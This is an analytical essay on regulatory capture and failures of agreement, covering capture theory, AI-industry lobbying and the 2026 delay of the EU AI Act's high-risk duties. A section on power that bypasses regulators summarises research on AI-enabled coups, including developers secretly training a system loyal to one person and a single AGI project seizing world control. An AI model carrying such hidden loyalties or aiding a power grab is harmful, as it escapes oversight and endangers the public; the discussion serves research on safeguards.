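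In one test, Stigler studied the weight limits American states had set for trucks, which competed with the railways. States tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned more trucks and where the railways mostly carried freight too far for trucks to compete. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although people now closely associate it with the idea.

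Stigler's claim was too sweeping, which ProMarket elsewhere lists first among five weaknesses of the article. During the 1970s, consumer groups gained power, and regulators didn't always side with business. The economist Sam Peltzman responded in 1976 with a model in which regulators seek support from several groups.

A small example shows why such a regulator won't give the industry everything it wants. Suppose a monopoly can produce at no cost and sells 12 − p units at a price of p dollars. Its profit, p(12 − p), is highest at a price of $6, when it earns $36. Cutting the price to $5.50 would cost the firm only 25 cents but make consumers more than $3 better off, so a regulator that favours the firm can still please consumers at almost no cost to the firm. If the regulator values a dollar of profit as much as two dollars for consumers, it would choose a price of $4. If it values a dollar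 of profit as much as ten dollars for consumers, it would still choose only about $5.70. It would choose $6 only if it didn't care about consumers at all.

Peltzman also points out that rules can benefit the public and still favour large firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of his examples. Drug companies must prove that new drugs are safe and effective, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. The US banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but the cost of complying drove many smaller banks out of business. Large firms benefited from these rules, but that doesn't prove they were responsible for them.

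### The price of an official's silence

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) explains why it is difficult for a legislature to stop its regulator from favouring a firm. The paper's model has three players: a firm, an agency that supervises it, and Congress, which decides what to pay them both. The agency can learn things about the firm that Congress can't.

In a simplified version, Congress wants a dam, which will cost the firm either $80 million or $100 million to build. The firm knows which, but Congress doesn't.

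1. Congress needs the dam in either case, so without more information it must offer $100 million. If the true cost is $80 million, the firm keeps the extra $20 million.
2. The agency investigates. Sometimes it finds proof that the cost is $80 million, and sometimes it finds nothing. It can hide proof but can't forge it.
3. If the agency reports the proof, Congress will pay only $80 million. Silence is therefore worth $20 million to the firm.
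4. Rewarding the agency's officials secretly is inefficient. A bribe could send everyone to prison, so the firm may have to use favours or the promise of a job. Suppose it costs the firm $2 to give the officials something they value at $1. The most they can then get for their silence is $10 million.
5. Congress can keep the agency honest by offering it more than $10 million for the proof.

In general, if the officials' silence is worth S to the firm, and each dollar of benefit to them costs the firm 1 + λ dollars, the reward for reporting must exceed S/(1 + λ). In this example S is $20 million and λ is 1, so a little over $10 million is enough. Congress still saves money, because the reward prevents a $20 million overpayment.

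Congress can reduce the necessary reward by making it more expensive for a firm to buy an official's silence. Suppose a ban on officials working for firms they have supervised raises a firm's cost of giving an official $1 of benefit from $2 to $4. The reward then has to exceed only $5 million. But Laffont and Tirole note that such bans are a problem when expertise is scarce, since people who understand an industry may refuse a government job that limits their later career.

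Congress can also make silence less valuable by auditing the firm's spending and letting the firm keep only half of the difference between $100 million and the true cost. That would cut the value of silence from $20 million to $10 million and halve the necessary reward. But the firm would also have less reason to save money. Laffont and Tirole found that the threat of capture pushes Congress towards weaker incentives of this kind. The threat can therefore raise the public's costs even if no official ever accepts a favour.

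*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991) concludes that a group has more power when it benefits from keeping Congress ignorant. Such a group can pay the agency to stay silent, while a group that wants the truth to come out has no reason to pay an agency that already gains by reporting it. Pressure from several groups doesn't necessarily cancel out. If a firm and an environmental group each want to hide a different fact, Congress has to guard against both.

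Laffont and Tirole assumed that Congress wants what is best for the public, which they admitted was an oversimplification. If the firm also influences Congress, there may be nobody left who wants to reward the agency for telling the truth.

### What counts as capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as both repeated and intentional. A rule that happens to suit an industry therefore doesn't qualify, though people often allege capture whenever a rule helps a company. Carpenter and Moss accept that another interest, such as a trade union, could also be the captor.

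The definition of capture includes intent because Stigler had recommended inferring a law's purpose from its effects, and that method can mislead. Almost every rule makes somebody richer, so a researcher who looks for a winner will usually find one. That winner may have been lucky or gained from a rule that also served the public.

Carpenter and Moss discuss the limits on cotton dust in American textile mills. The economist Kip Viscusi observed that large firms stopped asking for changes to the limits once they had complied with them. He presumed that the firms liked how the cost of complying kept new competitors out. Carpenter and Moss reply that the limits may have lasted because the public supported them, or because American institutions make any policy hard to change.

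Even a clear statement of intent may not prove capture. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president, advising him against trying to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways. He predicted that the commission would increasingly take the railways' view and protect them from harsher laws. Scholars have often quoted the letter as evidence that the railways captured the commission, but it proves only that Olney expected them to. Carpenter and Moss therefore set a three-part standard of proof for anyone who alleges capture.

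Carpenter and Moss concede that their intent requirement may miss some cases of capture. Executives who sincerely believe that whatever helps their company helps everyone may distort regulation as much as cynical ones do, but they aren't knowingly working against the public. Carpenter and Moss accept missing such cases because they think unfounded accusations are far more common.

They also distinguish between weak and strong capture. Suppose a rule would be worth 100 to the public without industry influence. If that influence reduces its value to 60, the capture is *weak*, because the public is still better off with the rule than without it. If the value falls to −20, the capture is *strong*, and the public would gain if the government abolished or completely replaced the rule.

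Stigler was mainly concerned with rules that keep competitors out. In *corrosive capture*, an industry gets officials to weaken a rule or stop enforcing it. Corrosive capture can also be weak or strong, as an imaginary licence for AI developers illustrates:

| | Capture that keeps competitors out | Corrosive capture |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | The licence makes AI safer, but costs so much that few new companies can afford it | Inspectors carry out the most important tests and skip the rest |
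| Strong | The licence keeps new companies out and does nothing for safety | Inspectors approve everything, so customers trust systems they should avoid |

Abolishing the licence would solve the problem in the lower left corner. In the lower right corner, it would end the false reassurance but leave the public without protection, so a new inspectorate might be a better remedy.

### Influence without a bargain

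In Laffont and Tirole's model, the firm offers the agency something in return for its silence. A firm can also influence officials without any exchange.

A company can capture a regulator through the information it provides. Regulators need facts that are expensive to collect, and a company can offer its own data for free. An agency with a small budget may accept the data even if they are less accurate than its own would be. Economists have modelled this as "soft" capture, in which the agency saves money and the company keeps more of its profit, without either promising the other anything. A company can also withhold important facts, or send officials more material than they have time to check.

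Culture can have a similar effect. The legal scholar James Kwak calls it *cultural capture* when officials adopt an industry's assumptions because they admire its leaders, share their social circles or see themselves as the same kind of people. Carpenter and Moss think cultural capture is more useful to companies for weakening rules than for keeping competitors out, since companies can all agree that they want lower costs. They would call it capture only if the companies had deliberately set out to change how officials think.

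A third method is *agenda-setting*, which means influencing which problems and proposals officials consider. Suppose two legislators would each accept up to four extra months of safety testing. If a company writes the only draft and it requires one extra week, both will vote for it because it is better than nothing. The company hasn't changed what either legislator wants, and the vote looks like unanimous support for safety.

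### Evidence from AI policy

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews early in 2024 with experts on AI policy, most of them in the United States, about how the AI industry was influencing US policy. Agenda-setting came up as an important method in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academic research in 10 and control of information in 9. One former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where legislators are at a disadvantage. Other interviewees mentioned the argument that regulation would make the United States lose an AI race with China.

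Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured US policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none at all, than about rules that would keep competitors out. One economist thought these barriers were irrelevant when training a model could cost a billion dollars. The group was small, and at the time none of the United States, Britain and the EU was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues had shown the interviewees a table of possible methods, which may have affected what they mentioned.

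In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) looked for methods of capture in 100 news articles. They took 25 from a collection made by experts and 75 from Reuters coverage around major AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. They identified 27 mechanisms and counted 249 instances. The most common included attempts to shape public debate and evasion of the law, such as ignoring copyright or privacy rules. The argument that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16% of the articles.

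A sample like this can't show how common capture is or whether any of the methods changed a rule, and Birhane and colleagues don't claim it can. The results also depended heavily on where the articles came from. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the experts' collection but only 3% of those from Reuters.

Classifying the articles also took a lot of judgement. Two people read each one separately. Before they discussed their differences, they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Companies also use some of the mechanisms, such as exaggerating what a technology can do or complaining about unfair rules, without capturing anything. The study is therefore better evidence of how the industry behaves than of whether that behaviour leads to capture.

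US agencies usually have to invite public comments before they make a rule, and some scholars fear that companies use this process to overwhelm regulators with technical material. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used language models to find the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information.

Businesses submitted more of these comments than any other group but cited relatively little evidence. In comments of the same length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone.

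However, the study didn't measure whether the comments influenced anyone. A company that can meet officials privately may not need to cite legal sources in its public comments. Companies may also leave the formal argument to their trade associations, which cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses did.

Groups other than AI developers could also capture an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of many established groups, including universities, healthcare providers, lawyers and media companies. Any of these might press the regulator for protection from competition, so capture could lead to strict rules as well as weak ones.

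### The 2026 midterm elections

The AI industry has also tried to influence who makes the laws. Birhane and colleagues mention that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman were among the backers of a campaign group that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies. Olson's logic suggests that such a group would face little organised opposition. But the news outlet Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the US midterm elections that November, while groups favouring stronger safety rules did well.

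By then, AI was no longer an obscure subject. The law firm WilmerHale reported in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that people blamed on data centres. Someone who fears losing a job has far more than $4 at stake, and someone who is going to vote anyway can take AI into account with no extra effort. The industry's opponents had also organised, which removed one of the conditions that make capture easy.

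The elections are still weak evidence about the industry's influence. Transformer judged that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so a campaign group's record may have depended largely on which party's candidates it backed.

Winning elections is only one way to influence policy. According to Transformer, strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature. If such a law passes, agencies will probably have to write detailed technical rules to carry it out. Few voters will follow that work, and AI developers will know more about the subject than the officials.

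### Control that bypasses the regulator

Lobbyists need the consent of officials, who can refuse. An actor with enough power of its own wouldn't need that consent, and some researchers think AI could give a small group that much power.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could reduce the number of people needed to seize a country. Those who seize power have always needed help from many others, including soldiers and civil servants, any of whom may refuse. Suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each has an independent 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If AI systems can do most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance rises to 77%. Real soldiers often wait to see which side is winning, so their decisions aren't independent, and the true difference could be smaller or larger.

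Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them.
- Someone inside a developer could secretly train a system to serve one person, and a government or army might then adopt it without knowing.
- A few people could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or weapons design.

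Each of these routes has obstacles. An army would have to hand a great deal of work to AI before its leaders could do without soldiers. Developers could train systems to refuse illegal orders, and independent auditors could look for hidden loyalties. Sharing the most powerful systems among several institutions would make it harder for any one group to get far ahead. But these safeguards have to be in place before anyone attempts a coup, and some of the people best placed to install them are people the safeguards are meant to restrain.

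Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers whether one project could gain power over the whole world. The first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can, might become a world government in practice even if nobody had planned it. The argument depends on several conditions:

- The developers succeed in making the AI do what they want, and the project's leaders have the final say over it.
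- The AI speeds up AI research so much that the project soon has systems far beyond human ability.
- The project can keep improving them without much help from outside.
- Nobody stops it in time.

The faster AI progresses, the greater the advantage a lead gives the project. If it is six months ahead of its closest rival, its systems are 1.4 times as capable as the rival's when AI's abilities double every year, and 64 times as capable when they double every month. Forethought thinks a project with a large enough advantage could disarm other countries without bloodshed or prevent them from building similar systems, but it calls these possibilities speculative.

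There are good reasons to doubt that events would go this way. Research may depend on slow experiments or scarce computer chips, which would give competitors time to catch up. The developers may lose control of what they build. The project's leaders, staff and funders may disagree about how to use their advantage.

Forethought considers a private company the least likely to succeed, because its government has far more physical force and can monitor the company or take it over. A government project wouldn't face that obstacle, but other countries could threaten war or cut off supplies needed to make chips. A coalition of governments would be harder to stop, especially if it included the whole chip supply chain. These differences are part of the case for and against having a single international project develop AGI.

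Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture doesn't fit this kind of power well. A project might gain control of the world without intending to, and might then use that control in ways that do or don't serve the public. The definition also requires a repeated pattern, but if the project's first decision were to disarm everyone else, it would be too late to wait for a second.

Ordinary capture could still make such an outcome more likely. A government can restrain a powerful company only if it knows what the company is doing and is willing to act. If the company had already persuaded officials not to inspect its most advanced systems, the government might find out about them too late.

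## Which analytical tools tell a failure to agree from capture?

A law on AI might stay unchanged for ten years because companies have captured the officials who could change it. But Carpenter and Moss warn that inertia, institutions that make any change difficult, or public support may also keep a rule stable. Researchers therefore have to find out what kept the rule unchanged.

### Two toolkits

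Researchers who study failures of agreement mostly use different tools from those who study capture. The first four tools in the table suit failures of agreement, and the last four suit capture.

| Tool | Question | Data | Measure | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff analysis | Would each actor hold back if the others did? | Costs, profits, stated plans | Gain from defecting, trust required | Where the actors' preferences came from |
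| Veto mapping | Which changes would every veto player accept? | Voting rules, stated positions | Size of the winset | Who chose the proposals |
| Institutional analysis | Which rules do people follow, and who enforces them? | Fieldwork, records of use and fines | How many of Ostrom's principles hold | Private influence on the rule-makers |
| Experiments | Does behaviour change when one rule changes? | Choices by volunteers or AI agents | Difference between groups | Careers, donations and years of contact |
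| Principal-agent models | What is an official's silence worth? | Costs, budgets, penalties | Smallest reward that keeps officials honest | A legislature with its own reasons to favour a firm |
| Comparing lobbying texts with rules | Did officials grant a company's requests? | Submissions, drafts, final laws | Share of requests granted | Other people who asked for the same thing |
| Career and funding networks | Who has worked for or paid whom? | Job histories, donations | Number and closeness of links | Whether a link changed any decision |
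| Tracing who did what when | Did the pressure come before the decision? | Dated letters, minutes, drafts | Order of events | Private meetings, and events with several causes |

The tools for analyzing failures of agreement take the actors' preferences and the list of proposals as given. Suppose a minister vetoes a testing law because she believes it would slow economic growth. A map of vetoes would show only that she is a veto player who prefers the status quo, whether she formed that belief by reading economics or through ten years of briefings from one company. If the company also wrote the only draft that legislators saw, the map would not show that either.

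The tools for studying capture, by contrast, make it too easy to find a culprit. The economist Roger Noll warned that a search for winners is "virtually certain to succeed". Suppose a company asks for 40 changes to a draft law and gets ten of them. A campaigner can make the company look very powerful by printing those ten requests beside the final text, even if consumer groups also asked for 40 changes and got ten. If governments had independently asked for eight of the company's ten, only two are left as possible evidence of its influence.

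*Detecting and Measuring Capture* (Carpenter, 2014) lists several reasons other than capture why a decision might match an industry's wishes. For example, officials may be representing voters who work in the industry, or the industry and the public may want the same thing. Researchers can guard against mistaking these cases for capture by counting the industry's failed requests as well as its successful ones, and by giving most attention to requests that nobody else made.

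### One seat between blocking and deciding

Voting rules sometimes show whether one actor could have decided an outcome alone. Suppose three parties hold 50, 49 and 1 of the 100 seats on a council, and a proposal needs 51 votes to pass. The largest party can block anything, because the other two have only 50 votes between them, but it can't pass anything without help from one of them.

The *Banzhaf index*, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures a party's power by how often it is decisive, meaning that a winning coalition would lose without it.

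| Winning coalition | Votes | Decisive parties |
|---|---|---|
| Large and medium | 99 | Both |
| Large and small | 51 | Both |
| All three | 100 | Large only |

The large party holds three of the five decisive positions, so its power is 3/5. The other two parties have 1/5 each, even though one has 49 seats and the other only one.

If the large party then wins one seat from the medium party, the seats are 51, 48 and 1. The large party, which could previously block proposals but not pass them alone, can now pass them alone or with any combination of the others. It is the only decisive party in all four winning coalitions, so it has all the power.

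This helps to explain why a council passes nothing. With 50 seats, the large party may have wanted a change but failed to find a partner. With 51, it could have passed the change alone, so the lack of a new rule was its own choice. That choice doesn't mean it has captured the council, since the party's voters may have wanted no new rule.

Formal votes can be a poor guide to real power. The index treats every coalition as equally likely, but the large and medium parties may never vote together. Then only the large and small parties can form a majority, and the party with one seat has as much power to block as the party with 50. Or the small party's only member may depend on the large party for campaign money, which in practice gives the large party 51 votes.

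The index also covers only proposals that reach a vote. The European Commission has no vote in the European Parliament or the Council, but it alone can propose most EU laws, so it has great influence over what they vote on. A company that persuades the Commission may never need to persuade a majority in either body.

### A standard of proof

Carpenter and Moss want anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

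1. Give an account of the public interest that other people could test and prove wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Show that the industry deliberately worked for this shift, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The first step is difficult because people disagree about how to measure the public interest. Some would use the repeated decisions of democratic majorities, and others would use cost-benefit analysis. In an article for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests comparing an agency's decisions with the purpose of the law it is carrying out, as courts already do. This works when an agency departs from the law, but less well when the legislature rewrites the law, because the benchmark then changes along with the policy.

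People who allege capture most often skip the third step or offer a motive in its place. Carpenter and Moss compare this to a murder case in which the victim quarreled bitterly with his son a few days earlier. The quarrel makes the son a suspect, but no court should convict him on that alone. Motive is even weaker evidence in regulation, since almost every company would prefer to pay less to comply with rules.

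Very few cases meet the whole standard. Carpenter and Moss think the closest in the United States is probably the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airlines' entry into the market until Congress abolished it. At a Senate hearing in 1975, a Justice Department official said that regulatory agencies had generally used their discretion to favour the companies they were supposed to regulate. Even in this case, Carpenter and Moss say, proof that the airlines' own actions caused the favouritism "remains elusive".

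Researchers can rarely read a company's private messages, so failing to meet this standard doesn't clear the company.

### Three counterfactual tests

Another approach is to ask how the outcome would have changed if one condition had been different. Three such changes are useful because they would affect each type of failure differently.

| Change | Coordination breakdown or commons collapse | Deadlock | Capture |
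|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one actor | Little changes, because the others still race or overuse the resource | The proposal passes only if that actor was the last hold-out | The policy probably changes |
| Let a smaller majority decide | Little changes if each actor still controls its own conduct | The proposal can pass without the hold-outs | Little changes if the captor controls the agenda |
| Make promises enforceable | Actors can hold back without fear of being cheated | Veto holders can trade votes or payments more easily | Little changes, unless the captor can also enforce its bargain with an official |

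Telling a failure to agree from capture takes more than one test. Removing one actor would change the outcome under capture, but also in a deadlock with a single hold-out. Considering whether the outcome would change if a smaller majority could decide helps to separate the two.

Imagining events without an actor can also give the wrong answer when an event has more than one sufficient cause. If two arsonists each start a fire big enough to destroy a house, the house would have burned down without either one, but both are still responsible. In politics, it therefore helps to ask whether the outcome would have come later or been milder without the actor, as well as whether it would have happened at all.

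Nobody can rerun history, so the answers are always partly guesswork. The best evidence comes from actual changes, such as when a draft law was revised or a decision rule was relaxed partway through.

### The AI Act's high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts special duties on providers of "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, assess exams or evaluate loan applications. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and a year later for AI in products that already have safety rules, such as lifts and toys. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted by the European Parliament and Council of the EU, postponed the duties by 16 months for stand-alone systems, to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months for AI in products, to 2 August 2028. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties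 would have begun, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Deadlock among the lawmakers can't explain the delay. The duties were already law and would have started automatically on the original date if Parliament and the Council had failed to agree. Someone therefore had to want the delay and gather a majority for it. By contrast, the AI Liability Directive was only a proposal when the Commission withdrew it, so a failure to agree left Europe without it.

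There are four main explanations: late technical standards, pressure from industry, pressure from the United States, and European governments' own wish for growth.

### Late standards

Standards translate the Act's general requirements into technical instructions, and a company that follows them can presume that its system complies. In 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025. *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), the bodies' briefing to national governments, recorded that the deadline had moved to August 2026, the month the duties were due to begin. It projected the first standards for the third or fourth quarter of that year.

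The bodies gave three reasons for the delay: the work was technically complex, participants from more than 20 countries had to reach a consensus, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard before. Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, also described heated debates over working methods and who could take part. So the standards committee, rather than the lawmakers, may well have failed to agree. But the work would have been slow even if everyone had agreed. Large companies also sit on the committee, and one that wanted a delay could have dragged out the drafting, though none of these accounts contains evidence that any did.

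Late standards made compliance harder, but they didn't legally require the EU to postpone the duties, because companies can comply without the standards. The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity* reports that the IT lawyer Joerg Heidrich thought a delay was inevitable because the August 2026 date was practically impossible to meet.

Guidance from the Commission could have made the date easier to meet, but the Commission missed its own February 2026 deadline for explaining which systems count as high-risk, Andrews reports in *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems*. Some national governments had also struggled to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules.

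### Pressure from industry

Euronews (2025) reported on 3 July that the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Siemens, Philips and Mistral, had asked for a two-year "clock-stop". A Commission spokesman ruled out any pause the next day (IAPP, *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*), but the Commission had changed its position by November.

Some of the other dates complicate the reading of that sequence as successful lobbying. Poland had raised a possible pause at a ministers' meeting on 5 June, and the Czech Republic had called for at least two years. MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025) notes that the Commission had said in June that it was open to a pause if compliance tools weren't ready. Between July and November, the standards bodies told governments that they expected to miss their deadline. The Commission gave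 late standards as its reason in November and had not invented that reason after the companies' letter, but the lobbying had also started before the letter.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) compares the Commission's proposals with the texts that lobbyists sent in. The trade associations CCIA and DigitalEurope, whose members include the largest American technology companies, had both asked for a delay of at least 12 months after standards became available, though CCIA would also have accepted guidance or codes of practice as the starting point. Meta wanted the Act paused while lawmakers reformed it. According to The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry* (2026), seven of the eight major changes in its comparison, which also covers privacy law, closely match the positions of large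 technology companies.

The dates match closely. If standards arrived at the end of 2026 and companies then had a year to adapt, the duties would begin at the end of 2027, almost exactly when they now will. But an official could have done the same calculation without any contact with lobbyists. The comparison also starts with changes that the two campaign groups opposed, so it doesn't show how many of the industry's requests the Commission turned down.

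The proposal to end a registration duty is better evidence of influence. Under the AI Act, a company may decide that a system used in a high-risk field isn't itself high-risk, but it must still register the system in a public database. The Commission proposed to drop this requirement, as DigitalEurope and another association, Dot Europe, had requested. Late standards don't explain the proposal, but a general wish to reduce paperwork might, so it doesn't prove that the associations influenced the Commission.

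Parliament and the Council then reversed it. De Smedt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus On AI*, reports that their agreement restored the registration duty and a stricter test for using sensitive personal data to look for bias. They also banned AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. Lawmakers did make some concessions of their own, such as moving most requirements for AI in machinery into the separate machine safety law, but even if the industry had captured the Commission, it had not captured the whole process.

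The campaign groups also warned of an alliance between large technology companies and the far right in Parliament, where Meta had met members of three right-wing groups 38 times. The final vote gives little evidence that such an alliance passed the law. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records that only 33 of the 174 members of those groups who took part voted in favour, while 135 abstained. Most Greens who took part voted for it. Parliament did not vote on the Commission's original version, which the right-wing groups might have supported more strongly.

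### Pressure from Washington and from European capitals

The evidence of American pressure comes largely from one report. *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025), a Financial Times article carried by the Irish Times, quotes an unnamed senior EU official who said the EU had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on changes to the AI Act. It also says that officials were wary of American retaliation, and that fear of a trade war or of losing American weapons and intelligence for Ukraine had already led them to accept a trade deal that August. Reuters said in *EU weighs pausing parts of landmark AI act* (2025) that it could not immediately verify the report.

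Contact with a foreign government is normal and doesn't prove that the government changed the law. Even proof of a threat wouldn't show that Europeans lost out. If the EU accepted a 16-month delay to keep weapons flowing to Ukraine, many Europeans might think the trade worthwhile.

On 18 November 2025, Space Daily reported that France and Germany were publicly calling for a 12-month postponement of parts of the Act and for "innovation-friendly" rules. The Commission published its proposal the next day, but the press had already described a draft on 7 November, so their call can't have prompted the proposal. However, the Commission had already been discussing the draft informally with national governments. On 7 November, the reported plan was a one-year grace period for companies that broke the high-risk rules. By 18 November, according to Euronews (2025), it was a postponement to December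 2027. The reports don't show who asked for the change.

The governments' wishes are hard to separate from industry's. France is home to Mistral and Germany to Siemens, and both companies signed the July letter. A French minister may support a delay because Mistral asked for one, or because she wants France to have a successful AI industry and would therefore agree with Mistral anyway. In either case, France would appear on a map of vetoes as an independent player.

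### Did the postponement amount to capture?

Carpenter and Moss's first step is hard to apply to the AI Act, which was meant both to protect people and to support innovation. Whether it was right to delay the Act's duties depends largely on what they would have achieved without standards. Suppose the duties would cost companies 10 a month with standards and 18 without, and the protection would be worth 15 a month to the public either way. Starting on time would then produce a net loss of 3 a month until the standards arrived, so it would be better to wait. If the protection were worth 20 a month, starting on time would produce a net gain of 2 a month, and the delay would be a mistake.

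Nobody seems to have published a serious estimate of this kind. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* criticises the wider package for lacking a comprehensive assessment of its effects and for its one-sided estimates of savings.

Any such estimate would also have to include effects that last beyond the 16-month delay. A system already on the market when the duties begin is largely exempt unless its design changes significantly. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, about hiring software. A product launched just before December 2027 could stay outside the rules indefinitely. The exemption was in the original Act, but the delay gives companies 16 more months to use it.

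Critics of the Act aren't satisfied either. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only delayed those demands. On that view, the delay served neither the public nor the industry very well.

The second step is easier on the industry's side of the question, since companies clearly gained time. Whether this moved policy away from the public interest depends on the missing estimate. On the third step, companies openly lobbied for a delay. The European companies said in their letter that they were not asking for "delay for delay's sake", but they would have said this whatever their motives, so it isn't evidence either way. Their lobbying may have caused part of the shift, but we can't tell from the public record how much.

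Another reason for caution is that Carpenter and Moss think deregulation is less likely to count as capture when elected lawmakers approve it than when an agency quietly stops enforcing a rule. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that Parliament backed its version of the delay in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45. The final law passed in June by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions.

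The counterfactual tests say more about causes:

- **Removing one actor.** No single party group was essential to the final vote. The largest, the centre-right European People's Party, supplied 167 of the votes in favour. If all 167 had voted against, the law would still have passed by 256 to 224. Without the American companies or the Trump administration, the standards would still have been late, and Poland and the Czech Republic would probably still have wanted a pause.
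- **Relaxing the decision rule.** An easier majority would have made no difference to lawmakers who already had a large one. In the standards committee, there was a real change of procedure. CEN and CENELEC (2025) agreed in October 2025 to let a small group finish six of the most delayed drafts, and CMS reports that they also cut the number of stages before publication. They still aimed only for the end of 2026. In CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, the expected date for several standards had slipped to April 2027. The new procedure may simply have come too late, so this is weak evidence that consensus wasn't the main obstacle.
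- **Making promises enforceable.** If the Commission could have bound itself to August 2026, companies would have had more reason to prepare. Once it had hinted at a pause, a company that spent heavily on compliance risked doing so too early. But a firm date would not have written the standards.

The most revealing counterfactual is one where the standards arrived in April 2025 as planned. The Commission would have lost its main argument for a delay, and the companies their best one. Some governments might still have wanted to relax the rules to promote growth, but they would have had to defend that openly. A delay would have been much harder to justify, though perhaps not impossible, since the US government was also pressing for one.

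The details of the final law fit this account. According to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI*, the Commission wanted a conditional delay, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates. The industry associations had asked for at least a year after the standards were ready. If the last standards arrive in April 2027, companies with stand-alone systems will have about eight months.

The record therefore best supports a mixed explanation, with the late standards as the main cause of the delay. They made some delay likely and gave companies and growth-minded governments a respectable reason to ask for one. Lobbying probably affected the rest of the Commission's proposal, especially the end of registration, more than it affected whether there would be a delay. American pressure may have mattered, but it has the weakest evidence of the four explanations. The evidence does not meet Carpenter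 and Moss's standard for capture, although dated records of the Commission's private meetings and drafts could still change that judgement.

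## Can a dominant actor cause deadlock or profit from it?

The distinction between failing to agree and capture would be much less useful if powerful actors regularly caused deadlock on purpose. An actor that likes the status quo can preserve it without winning a vote, by paying one veto holder to refuse or by encouraging a quarrel that would have started anyway. Outsiders will see only a failure to agree. The parliament of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth, a large state that its neighbours divided among themselves between 1772 and 1795, is an unusually well-documented case.

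### How one deputy could end a session

The Commonwealth's parliament, the Sejm, normally met for six weeks every two years. According to the Polish journal Teologia Polityczna, it had no procedure for majority voting. Supporters of a bill argued with its opponents until the opponents agreed to stay silent.

This worked for a long time, and the great majority of sessions before 1652 ended successfully. Lewandowska-Malec (2025), in *Uwagi na marginesie książki Michała Zbigniewa Dankowskiego Liberum veto. Chluba czy przekleństwo?*, describes how deputies postponed disputes to the next session, looked for a compromise, or passed laws that applied only in the regions whose deputies accepted them.

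In 1652 a deputy named Władysław Siciński refused to let a session of the Polish-Lithuanian parliament run past its time limit. Over the next few decades this kind of objection grew into the *liberum veto*, or "free veto". A session's laws passed or failed together, so a deputy who objected to one cancelled them all. In 1669 a deputy broke up a session early, and the session of 1688 ended before the deputies had elected a speaker.

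Of about 150 sessions between 1573 and 1763, 53 passed no laws, and the historian Jacek Jędruch attributes 32 of those failures to the liberum veto. The worst period came at the end, under King Augustus III. *Between Liberty and Crisis* (Perłakowski, 2021) describes 14 sessions from 1735 to 1762, of which only the 1736 session passed any laws. Opponents could also block a session without a formal veto, as in 1746, when they dragged out the debates and then objected to bringing in the candles deputies needed to continue after dark.

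### Who paid for the vetoes

Russia wanted a weak Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth that it could dominate, and Prussia wanted some of the Commonwealth's land. Kordel's *The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth in Eighteen-Century Alliance Treaties of the Neighbouring Countries, 1720–72* traces how they wrote these aims into treaties. In January 1719, King Augustus II joined an alliance that promised to protect Polish territory and help push out Russian troops, but the Polish part would take effect only if the Sejm ratified it.

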